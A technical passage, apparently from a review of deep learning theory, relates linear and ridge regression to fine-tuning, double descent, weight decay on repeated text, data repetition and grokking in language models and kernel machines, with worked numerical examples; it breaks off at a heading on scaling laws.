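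If fine-tuning is close to linear, regression theory can help explain why a model with over 100 million parameters does not overfit a few dozen examples. The fit is then a minimum-norm solution, which predicts well if the task lies along the strong directions of the pretrained kernel. Malladi and colleagues also use linearity to explain LoRA, a method that saves memory by training two small matrices for each large weight matrix. At the start of training, LoRA's gradients are random projections of the gradients in full fine-tuning. These projections roughly preserve inner products if the two matrices are large enough, so the kernel and predictions stay nearly the same. Both explanations take the pretrained kernel as given. Explaining how pretraining produces such a useful kernel requires an account of feature learning, which a linear model leaves out.

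## Double descent and regularisation in language models

In regression, test error peaks where a model can only just fit its training data, and a well-chosen penalty removes the peak. Image classifiers and translation networks show the same peak, but language models trained in the ordinary way do not, most likely because they never come close to fitting their training text exactly. When text is scarce and training repeats it many times, language models do overfit, and much stronger weight decay then lets larger models do better again. Regression theory suggests this should happen, but it matches the experiments only loosely.

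### Image classifiers and translation networks

In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) trained ResNet18s, five-layer convolutional networks and transformers (the architecture behind today's language models) at many sizes. They mostly used no weight decay and trained for a very long time, up to 4,000 passes through the data for ResNet18. On CIFAR-10 with 15% of the labels replaced by wrong ones, ResNet18's test error fell as the network got wider, rose to a peak where the network could just fit the training images, and then fell again. Changes that made the data harder to fit, such as adding more images or more wrong labels, moved the peak to larger networks.

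The wrong labels had a large effect on the peak. Without them, the CIFAR-10 curve only levelled off near the threshold, although the CIFAR-100 curve still had a peak. OpenAI's summary of the work describes the peak without label noise as smaller and easy to miss. Nakkiran's group thought that label noise stood in for misspecification. If someone changed labels by a fixed rule too complicated for the network to learn, the network would behave as if the changes were random. Omitted inputs act as noise in regression in the same way.

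The translation experiments come closest to language modelling, because the network predicts a translation word by word. The group trained six-layer transformers on 160,000 German–English sentence pairs from TED talks and on 200,000 English–French pairs. Test loss peaked at an intermediate model size, even without added noise. For some model sizes, increasing the training set from 4,000 to 18,000 sentence pairs made the translations worse, just as more data can hurt unregularised regression near the threshold.

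Double descent also appeared over training time. With noisy labels, a large ResNet18's test error fell, rose and fell again as training continued, while a medium-sized network's error fell and then rose. But Nakkiran and colleagues recorded no second descent over training time in any experiment without added label noise, including all the translation experiments.

Nakkiran et al. defined effective model complexity as the largest number of examples on which a training procedure reaches almost zero training error, a measure that covers model size, data and training time together. They proposed that test error can peak when this number is close to the number of training examples. The hypothesis is informal, because they set "almost zero" at 0.1 by rule of thumb and could not say how wide the range around the peak is. It explains why stopping training early usually removed the peak, though not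 for ResNets on CIFAR-100, since a network stopped early has not fitted its training data.

### Why ordinary pretraining avoids the threshold

Language models learn from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Their loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability they assign to the correct next token. A model would reach the interpolation threshold only if it predicted every token of its training text with near certainty.

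Ordinary pretraining supplies far more text than a model can memorise exactly. The Chinchilla study (Hoffmann et al., 2022) recommended about 20 training tokens per parameter, and developers who want small, cheap models now use up to about 2,000. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) estimates, from experiments on random strings, that a model can store about 3.64 bits per parameter. A model with 800 million parameters typically has a loss of about 2 nats, or 2.9 bits, per token, so memorising 20 tokens per parameter exactly would take about 58 bits per parameter, roughly 16 times its capacity.

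Most of the text also appears only once during training, so the training loss is close to the loss on unseen text, and the model has little opportunity to fit accidental features of particular passages.

Linear regression behaves similarly this far below the threshold. With 20 examples per parameter, signal strength 5 and noise variance 1, the formula for uncorrelated inputs gives an excess error of 0.053. The best ridge penalty reduces this error by only about 1%, far less than near the threshold. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports a comparable result for models with a billion parameters. In a single pass over 96 billion tokens, weight decay brought no benefit, and training converged faster without it.

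*Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that double descent generally does not appear in the main scaling studies (Kaplan and colleagues, 2020; Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022), and suggests that forms of regularisation such as early stopping may be the reason. For runs that see their text once, distance from the threshold seems enough to explain the absence. Developers who follow the Chinchilla recommendation add data along with parameters, so their models get no closer to the threshold as they grow. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) treats it as established that loss falls steadily with scale.

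### Training repeatedly on 200 million tokens

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) studied pre-training with limited text but unlimited computing power. They limited the training data to 200 million tokens of web text and used models with 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The largest had seven parameters per token, 140 times the Chinchilla ratio.

With the usual weight decay of 0.1, too many passes through the text made the loss on unseen text rise. Larger models helped little even after the group tuned the learning rate and the number of passes for each size, and the 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than the one with 600 million. The group then tuned weight decay as well, changing one setting at a time until no single change improved the result. These were the best settings:

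| Setting | 150M | 300M | 600M | 1.4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Passes through the text | 16 | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| Weight decay | 0.8 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 3.2 |

The best weight decay for the two largest models was about 30 times the usual value. Loss now fell with every increase in size, and the group fitted it with

$$L(N) = \frac{0.05}{N^{1.02}} + 3.43,$$

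where $N$ is the number of parameters in billions. Doubling the model roughly halves the gap to a floor of 3.43, compared with an estimated best loss of 3.75 for the standard settings. The curve has three fitted numbers and only four data points, so the exponent deserves little weight. The estimated floor was more stable, moving by at most 0.02 across three repetitions.

Averaging several models lowered the estimated floor on the loss further. Kim and colleagues trained models with 300 million parameters from different random starting weights and data orders, then averaged their outputs before converting them to probabilities. As they added models, the loss approached an estimated floor of 3.34, and three models were enough to get below 3.43. Doubling the number of passes through the data and halving the weight decay reduced the floor to 3.27. Each model overfitted more, but the average improved,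 as in a random forest of fully grown trees. Using larger models as well as more of them lowered the estimated floor to 3.17.

Later experiments support the need for strong weight decay. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) found that weight decay of 0.1 did not prevent overfitting on repeated text, and that results improved steadily up to 0.5, the highest value tested. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) trained models with up to 664 million parameters on 100 million tokens. Large weight decay helped both ordinary language models and diffusion language models, which learn to restore masked words. The diffusion models avoided the worst overfitting even with weak weight decay, which suggests that random masking is also a form of regularisation.

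### How well the regression theorem fits

Kim and colleagues say that the steady improvement they found agrees with theory for overparameterised regression. The closest result is a theorem on ridge regression by Nakkiran, Venkat and others, which shows that a larger model is never worse on average than a smaller one if each uses the best penalty for its size.

The theorem does not cover the language-model experiment. Besides its assumptions about the data, it requires squared error and an exact solution to the penalised problem. A language model learns its own features from tokens that depend on one another, uses a different loss, and stops training after a set number of passes through the data. AdamW also shrinks the weights directly at each step, which is not equivalent to adding a ridge penalty to the loss. The theorem also does not predict a power law or an exponent near 1. The mechanism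 might still carry over, with regularisation limiting how strongly a flexible model responds to chance patterns in its data.

The tuned values offer some support for this. In regression, the best ridge penalty per training example is proportional to the number of parameters per example. Kim and colleagues likewise found that the best weight decay rose with model size and fell with the amount of text. It rose exactly in proportion to size from 150 million to 600 million parameters, and stayed around 0.8 when the ratio of parameters to tokens was fixed.

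But AdamW shrinks the weights at each step by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the weight decay, and the best learning rate was lower for the larger models. At each run's highest learning rate, the shrinkage per step was 0.24%, 0.48%, 0.32% and 0.32% for the four sizes. The two larger models also took half as many steps. The table therefore does not show that larger models needed more regularisation in the sense of the theorem.

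Weight decay alone was also not enough. When the group used a weight decay of 0.8 for every size and tuned only the other settings, loss no longer fell steadily. When they fixed the number of passes at 16 and tuned the rest, the improvement levelled off much sooner. Fewer passes also limit overfitting, so the smooth curve depends on at least two kinds of regularisation, whereas the theorem requires only one.

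Part of the original problem may have been the shape of the largest model. It had 16 layers, while the 600-million-parameter model had 24, because the group used default configurations without noticing that they were unusual. With standard weight decay, the smaller model's loss was only about 0.02 lower, but it stayed slightly ahead even with 1.6 billion tokens, where overfitting should have been weaker. Kim and colleagues doubt that the shape matters much, since tuned weight decay put the larger model ahead despite its fewer layers. They also found that, with four passes for every model, training loss kept falling with size while loss on unseen text rose, as expected from overfitting.

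Strong weight decay could also help by changing how training proceeds. In Kim and colleagues' runs, it slowed learning at first, sped it up near the end, and allowed a higher learning rate and more passes over the data. But it gave no benefit in the single-pass experiment, which suggests that this isn't the whole explanation, because an improvement in training should also help when every token is new.

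The results for averaged models fit regression theory less well. Kim and colleagues found that several small models beat one large model, and they acknowledge that some theoretical models of scaling, including one based on random features, do not predict this. They cite Allen-Zhu and Li's explanation that data contain several useful features and each network tends to learn only some of them, so averaging several networks covers more features. That explanation depends on feature learning, which does not happen in regression on fixed features.

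### The missing second descent

Kim and colleagues' curve for standard weight decay ends where the loss first rises, so it fits an ordinary U shape and double descent equally well. By the rough estimate of 3.64 bits per parameter, a model with about 300 million parameters could store everything unpredictable in 200 million tokens. The 1.4-billion-parameter model was therefore large enough to be well past the threshold, but its best standard run made only four passes through the text, probably too few to fit it exactly. Kim and colleagues did not train a larger model with weak weight decay to see whether the loss would fall again.

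Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, looked at a much wider range of runs. They trained hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters, on 50 million to 6 billion different tokens, for up to 16 passes. The simplest version of their formula is

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^\alpha} + \frac{B}{\big(U(1+R)\big)^\beta} + P\,R\,\frac{N}{U},$$

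where $N$ is the number of parameters, $U$ the number of different tokens and $R$ the number of passes after the first. The first three terms are the Chinchilla law: a minimum loss, the cost of a model that is too small and the cost of too little training data. The last term is the cost of overfitting, with a fitted coefficient $P$. It grows with every repetition, and faster in larger models.

The overfitting term never falls as the model grows, so this formula has no second descent. A more flexible version that also has no second descent fitted their results almost perfectly, so those runs are unlikely to have had a large one. Raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 reduced $P$ by about 70%, which agrees with Kim and colleagues' finding.

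Even when text is scarce, the formula can give a larger optimal model size than the Chinchilla law. For 250 million unique tokens and a fixed amount of computation, it gave 700 million parameters and five passes through the text, while the Chinchilla law gave 280 million parameters and twelve passes. Lovelace and colleagues trained both models, and the larger one had a loss of 3.13, compared with 3.23 for the smaller. With computation fixed, a larger model is trained on the text fewer times and so has less opportunity to overfit.

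Fraij and Dauncey (2025), in *Double Descent as a Lens for Sample Efficiency*, searched for double descent at a very small scale. They trained 12-layer transformers of many widths on about 302,000 tokens of Shakespeare. After 21 passes through this text, the test loss of ordinary language models began to rise with width, peaking at an embedding size (the length of the vector that represents each token) of around 400. For diffusion models, the rise appeared after 33 passes and the loss peaked at around 600. Neither kind had a pronounced second descent, even with weight decay of 0.1, and the loss stayed high in much wider models. The peak disappeared with early stopping.

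These curves may be unrelated to the interpolation threshold. Fraij and Dauncey located the threshold by the peak in test loss and did not separately check where training loss reached zero. A model with an embedding size of 400 has roughly 23 million weights in its layers alone, about 76 for each training token, so a shortage of parameters can hardly explain why smaller models failed to fit the text. Fraij and Dauncey suggest that the strong second descent seen in image classifiers may not apply to language models. One tiny dataset is weak evidence for that, especially since translation networks had already shown double descent in 2019.

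### Text repeated within a larger dataset

The clearest second descent in language models came from repeating part of the training data. In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022), Hernandez, Brown and colleagues trained each model on 100 billion tokens, some of which were copies of a small subset of the data. When copies made up 90% of the tokens and each copied passage appeared between 100 and 10,000 times, the loss on new text fell, rose and fell again during training. When copies made up 50%, the loss had a long plateau instead of a peak.

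Repeating even 0.1% of the data 100 times raised the loss of an 800-million-parameter model almost to that of a 340-million-parameter model, although 90% of the tokens were still unique. The loss rose less when more text was repeated fewer times or less text was repeated more times. The damage peaked at about the point where the model's loss on the repeated passages approached zero, which resembles an interpolation threshold.

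Hernandez and colleagues explain the peak as a trade-off between lower loss on the repeated data and higher loss on everything else. Suppose a model has a loss of 2.0 on ordinary text. If memorising the repeated tenth of its data reduces the loss there to zero but raises the loss on everything else to 2.2, the average training loss still falls, to 0.9 × 2.2 = 1.98. Training therefore favours memorisation even though the model gets worse on new text. A tiny subset takes little capacity to memorise, and a large subset repeated only a few times is too hard to memorise, so the damage is greatest between these extremes.

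Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, repeated the experiment with Chinchilla-style training budgets and models of 34 million to 344 million parameters. Copies always made up 10% of the tokens. The loss again peaked at an intermediate number of repetitions, where it was 1.0% to 4.2% higher than without copies. The smallest model did worst with about 1,400 repetitions of 50,000 tokens, and the largest with about 155 repetitions of 4.5 million tokens. At its worst, the largest model did as well as a model trained without copies on two-thirds of the computation, though this estimate comes from a curve fitted to six runs.

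They then reproduced the peak in a linear regression model that is given only some of the relevant inputs. Every copy of an example contains the same noise from the omitted inputs. Averaging the rents of 100 different flats, for example, gives an estimate with variance $\sigma^2/100$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single rent. If ten of the 100 entries are copies of one flat, the variance nearly doubles, to $0.019\sigma^2$. Deleting all ten copies would reduce it to $0.011\sigma^2$, so the estimate is better without the repeated flat.

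In regression with several inputs, the excess error is

$$\sigma^2\,\mathrm{tr}\!\left[(C_u+rC_d)^{-1}(C_u+r^2C_d)(C_u+rC_d)^{-1}\right],$$

where $\sigma^2$ is now the variance due to the omitted inputs, $r$ is the number of copies of each repeated example, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. $C_u$ and $C_d$ are $X^\top X$ for the unique examples and for one copy of each repeated example. The copies add weight in proportion to $r$ but noise in proportion to $r^2$.

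Suppose there are 100 visible inputs, 900 unique examples and 100 further rows filled with copies, and $\sigma^2 = 1$. If the unique examples are spread evenly over all directions and the repeated ones are perpendicular to one another, the formula gives these values:

| Copies of each repeated example | Number of repeated examples | Excess error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no repetition) | 100 | 0.100 |
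| 2 | 50 | 0.109 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.130 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.130 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.118 |

With two copies of each example, no example has much extra influence. If one example has 100 copies, the fit reproduces it almost exactly, but this distorts only one of the 100 directions. The error is highest at an intermediate number of copies, as in the language models. Chudnovsky and colleagues also found that the most harmful number of repeated examples grows with the number of visible inputs, just as the most harmful amount of repeated text grew with model size.

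This regression has far fewer inputs than examples, so its peak does not come from the near-singular matrix of inputs that causes ordinary double descent. It shows that copied examples can produce such a peak without attention layers, depth or any particular training method. But it does not explain all the effects of repetition on the language models. Hernandez and colleagues found that 3% repeated text could make a model as poor at copying a passage from its input as a model a third of its size, while its general loss matched that of a model at most 15% smaller. The damage coincided with weaker induction heads, which are circuits that continue a pattern seen earlier in the text, and a linear regression has no such circuits.

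## Grokking in linear regression and kernel machines

In grokking, a network fits its training data early but predicts new data well only much later. Linear regression can show the same delay even though its features never change, so delayed generalisation does not require feature learning. But experiments with kernel machines suggest that models solve the arithmetic tasks on which researchers first saw grokking by learning features. In language models, researchers have so far found evidence of much shorter delays on particular skills.

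### The original observation

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a two-layer transformer with about 400,000 parameters to fill in tables of operations. Most of the tables used modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. The best-known example is division modulo 97, where dividing $x$ by $y$ means finding the number that gives $x$ when multiplied by $y$. Modulo 7, for instance, 3 divided by 5 is 2, because 2 × 5 = 10, which wraps round to 3. The network received each number as an unrelated symbol and had to work out one half of the table from the other.

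The model answered nearly all the training questions correctly within 1,000 steps. It barely generalised to the held-out half until step 100,000, and became nearly perfect there only after about a million steps. The loss on the held-out questions rose between about step 100 and step 100,000, then fell again. The group used no weight decay in this run, to show how late generalisation can begin.

Long delays were typical when the training set was barely large enough for the network to learn the table. With more data, training and test accuracy rose almost together. When the network saw 25–30% of the entries in a table of permutations of five objects, removing one percentage point of the data lengthened the median time to generalise by 40–50%. With weight decay, the network needed less than half as much data as with most other changes to the training procedure. The network never learned some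 tables, such as $x^3 + xy^2 + y$ modulo 97, even from 95% of the entries.

### Explanations for neural networks

In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) attribute the delay in generalisation to the size of the weights. Plotted against weight size, training loss is typically L-shaped, because weights of any sufficiently large size can fit the data, while test loss is U-shaped, because only a limited range of sizes generalises. A network that starts with large weights can therefore fit the training data quickly, but weight decay takes a long time to shrink the weights into that range. Liu and colleagues used this explanation to produce grokking on images, language and molecules, and to remove it from arithmetic tasks.

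Shrinking weights cannot fully explain grokking. Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025), in *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, trained a network on addition modulo 97 with a penalty on the absolute values of the weights instead of their squares. The network still generalised late, even though the sum of its squared weights grew. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) notes that weight size and grokking are often correlated, but that the causal relationship remains unclear.

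A more popular explanation is that the network slowly builds a general algorithm. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, summarise the version by Nanda and colleagues, who found such an algorithm inside a transformer. In their account, the network first memorises the answers, then gradually strengthens the general algorithm, and finally removes the memorised part. For modular addition, the algorithm amounts to adding angles. On a 12-hour clock, 9 is 270 degrees and 5 is 150 degrees. Their sum, 420 degrees, is the same position as 60 degrees, which is 2.

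Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, propose that grokking occurs when a network starts learning features late in training. The network begins in the lazy regime, where it behaves like kernel regression with its initial features. These can fit the training data but not predict the labels of new data, and the network learns better features only after training loss is already low. Besides a lazy start, this requires an initial kernel whose top eigenvectors align poorly with the labels, and a dataset large enough to allow generalisation but not so large that training and test loss fall together.

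If this is right, an engineer can avoid the delay by choosing better starting weights. *Position* (2025), a paper on networks built from linear layers, describes grokking as a special case of poor initialisation. This fits the MNIST experiment by Jeffares and colleagues, in which ordinary starting weights removed most of the delay.

### Why accuracy can jump while loss falls smoothly

Linear regression doesn't involve learning features or building an algorithm, so delayed generalization in it must have another cause. Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2023), in *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, trained a linear student model to match the outputs of a linear teacher model. The inputs were independent and normally distributed, and the teacher's outputs contained no noise.

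Suppose there are two input directions, and new examples have variance 1 in both. The training examples happen to have variance 1 in one direction but only 0.01 in the other. The student's coefficients start with an error of 1 in each direction, so the initial test loss is 1 + 1 = 2 and the training loss is 1 + 0.01 = 1.01.

Gradient descent corrects the two errors at different speeds because the second one barely affects training loss. If the learning rate is set so that each step multiplies the first error by 0.9, each step multiplies the second by 0.999. After 35 steps, the first error has almost vanished and training loss is below 0.01, but test loss is still 0.93. Test loss takes about 2,300 steps to fall below 0.01. For nearly all of that time it falls by about 0.2% per step, and the student learns nothing qualitatively new.

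Accuracy makes this steady decline look like a jump. Levi and colleagues count a prediction as correct if its squared error is below a threshold $\varepsilon$. The errors are normally distributed with a variance equal to the loss $L$, so accuracy is

$$\operatorname{erf}\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{2L}}\right),$$

where erf is the error function, which gives the probability that a normally distributed error stays within the threshold. Accuracy is 8% when the loss is 100 times the threshold, 25% at ten times, 68% when the two are equal and 95% when the loss is a quarter of the threshold. With $\varepsilon = 0.04$ in the example, training accuracy passes 95% at step 35, when test accuracy is about 16%. Test accuracy passes 95% only around step 2,300. Graphs of grokking usually show training steps on a logarithmic scale, which makes the rise look more sudden.

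With many inputs, the length of the delay depends mainly on $g$, the number of inputs per training example. The weakest direction in the training data has a variance of about $(1-\sqrt g)^2$ and dominates both losses late in training. For $g<1$, test loss is then about $1/(1-\sqrt g)^2$ times training loss, and both shrink at the same rate. For a very small threshold, the delay is

$$\frac{\ln\frac{1}{1-\sqrt g}}{2\eta(1-\sqrt g)^2},$$

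where $\eta$ is the learning rate. With $\eta = 0.01$, this gives about 40 steps for $g = 0.1$, 700 for $g = 0.5$ and 56,000 for $g = 0.9$. The delay becomes infinite at the interpolation threshold, $g=1$, because of the same near-zero singular values that cause the double-descent peak. Beyond it, the student never fully generalises without weight decay, since some directions contain no training data at all.

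The formulas also described two-layer networks well in some cases, including one with a nonlinear hidden layer of 200 units. Levi and colleagues conclude that grokking in their model is an artefact of how they measure accuracy and does not mark a change from memorisation to understanding. This does not show that grokking in the original transformer has the same explanation, because test loss in the linear model falls from the first step, whereas in the transformer it rose for about 100,000 steps before it fell.

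Even an abrupt jump in test accuracy is weak evidence for a change inside the model. *On Grokking and the Dynamics of Generalization* (Amir, 2026) constructs a family of models with fixed features in which the grokking delay grows without limit while test accuracy rises from zero to one in less and less time. The change in test loss during that rise shrinks towards zero.

### Ridge regression and the starting weights

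A linear model with more parameters than examples can generalise long after it has fitted the training data if it is trained with weight decay. Gradient descent on the training loss leaves the coefficients unchanged in directions along which the training data do not vary, so their random starting values remain after the model has fitted the data and make its predictions on new cases worse. Weight decay shrinks these values slowly, multiplying them by $1-\eta\lambda$ at each step, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is the strength of the decay.

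Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026), in *To Grok Grokking*, turned this into a proof. For noise-free answers, enough examples and parameters, and a small enough penalty, they show that the model fits the training data early, keeps predicting badly for a long time and eventually predicts well. Suppose there are $n$ examples and $p$ normally distributed inputs of variance $1/p$, and the starting weights have variance $\nu^2$. With high probability, the time $t_1$ at which training loss falls below $\varepsilon$ and the time $t_2$ at which test loss does so satisfy

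$$t_1 \le \frac{n\ln(14p\nu^2/\varepsilon)}{2\eta s^2}, \qquad t_2 \ge \frac{\ln\!\big((p-n)\nu^2/(8p\varepsilon)\big)}{2.02\,\eta\lambda},$$

where $s$ is the smallest nonzero singular value of the table of inputs.

The standard experiment has 100 examples, 1,000 inputs, $\nu^2 = 1$, $\eta = 1$, $\lambda = 0.0001$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$. Here $s^2$ is about 0.47 when $X$ has the stated variance, so the model fits the data within about 1,500 steps but cannot generalise before about step 12,000. A penalty ten times weaker raises this lower limit on generalisation to 120,000 steps without changing the time to fit the data, so weakening the penalty can make the delay arbitrarily long. Larger starting weights lengthen both times, but only logarithmically. With fewer examples the model fits the data sooner, and extra inputs have little effect. The measured times followed these trends, and so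 did those of a two-layer network trained to output zero for every input.

The student in the standard regression experiment hardly has to learn anything. The teacher's squared coefficients sum to 1, so its outputs have a variance of only 0.001, and a model that always predicts zero already has a test loss of a tenth of the threshold. The delay is the time weight decay takes to erase the random starting weights. The theorem also covers teachers that are harder to learn, but its lower bound on the delay still comes from those weights.

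Miller and colleagues needed an even more contrived setup to produce grokking in linear regression. They used two training examples and added three misleading inputs, $x^2$, $x^3$ and $\sin(100x)$, to the useful input $x$. The starting weight was 0.0005 for the useful input and 0.9 for each of the others. Grokking occurred only with weight decay. The model fitted the training examples long before it classified new ones well, and in some runs its validation accuracy never reached 100%.

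They found grokking more easily in Gaussian processes, the probabilistic form of kernel regression, with ordinary starting values. In one task, the answer depended on whether an odd number of three inputs were switched on, and they added 37 irrelevant inputs. The delay in generalisation disappeared when they removed the penalty on complexity. Fitting these models changes how quickly the similarity between inputs falls with distance, so the kernel adapts to the task. The linear example is therefore better evidence that a model can grok with fixed features.

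The penalty does seem to play the same role in networks. Notsawo and colleagues prove, under conditions on the loss at the starting weights, that the late phase takes time proportional to $1/(\eta\beta)$, where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. The result covers many penalties besides weight decay, as long as they favour a solution that generalises. For example, if a teacher uses only a few inputs, a network generalises late with a penalty on absolute values but never with weight decay alone. Their networks also took longer to learn modular addition when $\eta\beta$ was smaller. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) likewise divides training into a fast phase that fits the data and a slow one that reduces the norm of the weights.

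### Kernel machines that learn features

Modular arithmetic is harder than these regression tasks because the model has to discover a rule that is not apparent in its inputs. Ordinary kernel machines cannot learn new features. Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in non-neural models*, therefore used the Recursive Feature Machine, an algorithm that alternates between fitting a kernel machine and changing its measure of similarity.

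Each round starts with an exact fit to the training data. The algorithm then measures which input directions affect the prediction $f$ most, using the matrix

$$G = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \nabla f(x_i)\,\nabla f(x_i)^\top.$$

Here the gradients describe how the prediction changes with the inputs, not with the weights as in the neural tangent kernel. If the model has several outputs, the algorithm adds up their matrices. It then puts the square root of $G$ into the kernel and fits the data again. This makes influential directions count more when the kernel compares two inputs.

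The group applied this to addition, subtraction, multiplication and division modulo 61. Training loss was zero in every round because each fit was exact. For about the first eight rounds, test accuracy stayed near zero and test loss hardly changed. Accuracy then rose quickly to 100%. Test loss also changed sharply, so the threshold effect in the linear model cannot explain this jump.

The features improved throughout those eight rounds. For addition and subtraction, the final matrices had a striped pattern in which each entry linking two numbers depended only on their sum or difference in modular arithmetic. Multiplication and division produced the same pattern once the researchers reordered the numbers. The matrices approached this pattern almost linearly from the start. The loss did not reflect this progress, and measuring it required knowing either the finished model or the pattern it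 would learn.

The group then tested whether these features were enough. They gave an ordinary kernel machine inputs transformed by a random matrix with the same kind of stripes, and it learned addition and multiplication without learning any features itself. They also found stripes in networks with one hidden layer. With 17.5% of the table for training, networks that received the transformed inputs reached 100% test accuracy within several hundred passes through the data, while networks with ordinary inputs had not reached it after 3,000. These interventions are stronger evidence than the resemblance between the two learning curves, because supplying the features removed most of the delay.

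Mallinar and colleagues also prove that a kernel machine with suitable striped features carries out the angle algorithm for subtraction when it has the complete table. They only conjecture that this explains how the machine learns from part of the table.

Their machine groks without weight decay or gradient descent, so neither is necessary for grokking in general. They also argue against a late switch to feature learning, because the machine's features improve from the first round. The evidence is less clear for their networks, where most measures of the features also improved early but one was slow to improve for addition and subtraction.

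### One curve with several possible causes

A linear model with fixed features can generalise late, so late generalisation does not require feature learning. Feature learning could still cause the delay in a transformer. On modular arithmetic it is the more likely cause, because a kernel machine fails with the original inputs but succeeds with striped features.

The linear results also leave parts of the original observation unexplained. Power and colleagues saw their longest delay without weight decay, but a linear model with more parameters than examples and random starting weights never fully generalises without it. Ridge regression probably explains why large starting weights and weak regularisation prolong the delay in many networks, but not how a network learns to answer arithmetic questions it has never seen.

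Both causes can operate in the same model. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) analyses a model that has to learn one useful feature among many irrelevant inputs. Near the interpolation threshold, the irrelevant inputs can keep test accuracy low even after the model has learned the useful feature almost correctly. According to *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (2025), the absence of a delay may mean that a network learned good features early, never left the lazy regime, or learned features that do not generalise.

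### The proposed link with double descent

In *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent*, Davies, Langosco and Krueger (2023) argue that grokking and double descent are the same phenomenon. In their account, a network learns several patterns at different speeds. It first learns simple heuristics that generalise well, then memorises, which generalises badly, until a slower pattern that generalises well takes over. If the heuristics are useful, test accuracy rises, falls and rises again, as in double descent. If they are nearly useless, accuracy stays low until the slow pattern arrives, as in grokking.

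They expressed this as a small mathematical model in which each pattern has a speed, a maximum accuracy on the training data and a degree of generalisation. The model can produce both curves, but this is weak support for their account because they chose these values by hand. Their account also implied that grokking should appear as a network grows, which nobody had shown. They trained transformers of different widths on division modulo 97 for 400,000 steps. As width increased, test loss fell, rose around the width at which the networks could fit the training data, and then fell again.

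Weight decay is harder to explain with this account. It can suppress double descent by limiting what a network fits, but it speeds up grokking. Davies and colleagues suggest that it hinders memorisation and so helps the network learn the slow pattern, but they did not test this.

In linear regression, delayed generalisation and double descent can share a cause, but each can occur without the other. Small singular values slow learning in some directions, which delays generalisation, and they amplify noise, which produces the double-descent peak. The teacher in Levi and colleagues' model adds no noise, so its fully trained students have no error peak at the interpolation threshold, but the delay is still longest there. Double descent also appears in least-squares solutions computed directly, with no training period in which generalisation could be delayed.

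Grokking also depends on model size. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) finds that the range of sizes with consistent grokking narrows as the modulus grows. For moduli 193, 197 and 199, no tested size showed delayed generalization in all ten runs.

### Grokking in language-model pretraining

The original definition of grokking does not apply to ordinary pretraining, because a language model sees most of its text once and never fits all of it exactly. So researchers look for a delay between learning some part of the text and gaining a related skill.

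Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, examined ten checkpoints of OLMoE, a model with seven billion parameters that sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks, called experts. They counted a passage as memorised once its loss was low and stayed close to its final value. They matched groups of passages with similar benchmark questions on mathematics, programming, common sense and specialist knowledge. Accuracy on the matched questions often rose well after the loss on the passages had levelled off, and the delay was longer for passages learned later. During this time, the sequences of experts that processed different passages became more similar.

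Li and colleagues call this local grokking and report no single delayed jump across most of the data. Their evidence has a basic weakness because, in a single pass, the loss on a passage can become low before the model has trained on it. The study counts that low loss as memorisation, although it reflects generalisation from other text. The group also fine-tuned every checkpoint before testing it, and Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) object in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* that some of the improvement may come from this fine-tuning.

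Muckatira and colleagues tested language models' grammar without fine-tuning them. They trained models with 35 million to 130 million parameters on about 200 million tokens of web text and checked whether the models preferred correct sentences to incorrect ones, such as "this sketch" to "this sketches". They separated examples whose key phrase appeared word for word in the training text from those whose phrase did not. In five of six sets of examples, the 60-million-parameter model reached 80% accuracy 100 to 900 steps earlier on phrases it had seen than on the others, and in the sixth there was no delay. The delays did not appear when the same examples were divided at random.

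This is better evidence that generalisation can lag behind exposure, but the delays are far shorter than the thousandfold gap in modular division. Of 67 sets of examples, the researchers excluded 19 that the model learned too early and 27 on which it never reached 80%, and further checks left six. Even when a phrase was unseen, the model may have met the same grammatical rule in other phrases. Phrases that occur in web text probably also contain words that are more common, which would make them easier, and the random divisions do not control for this.

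Other studies find that a language model's internal structure can change before its performance does. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, cites work in which attention patterns that track syntax formed before scores on a grammar test improved. In another study, circuits for recalling facts formed while the model's factual knowledge was not improving. Both findings resemble the hidden progress in the kernel machine. The review concludes that no study has yet shown that the numerical results on grokking carry over directly to large-scale pretraining, where the amount of data, the weight decay and the number of passes over the data differ.

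## Scaling laws in linear regression

The loss of a language model falls as a power of its size and of the amount of training text. Linear regression reproduces these scaling laws if the variances of its inputs also follow a power law. The derivation explains the shape of the curve and why extra parameters stop helping when data are scarce, but the exponent has to come from the data. Real networks also often improve faster than models with fixed features, and transformers produce similar curves even on data that contain no power law.

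### The measured law

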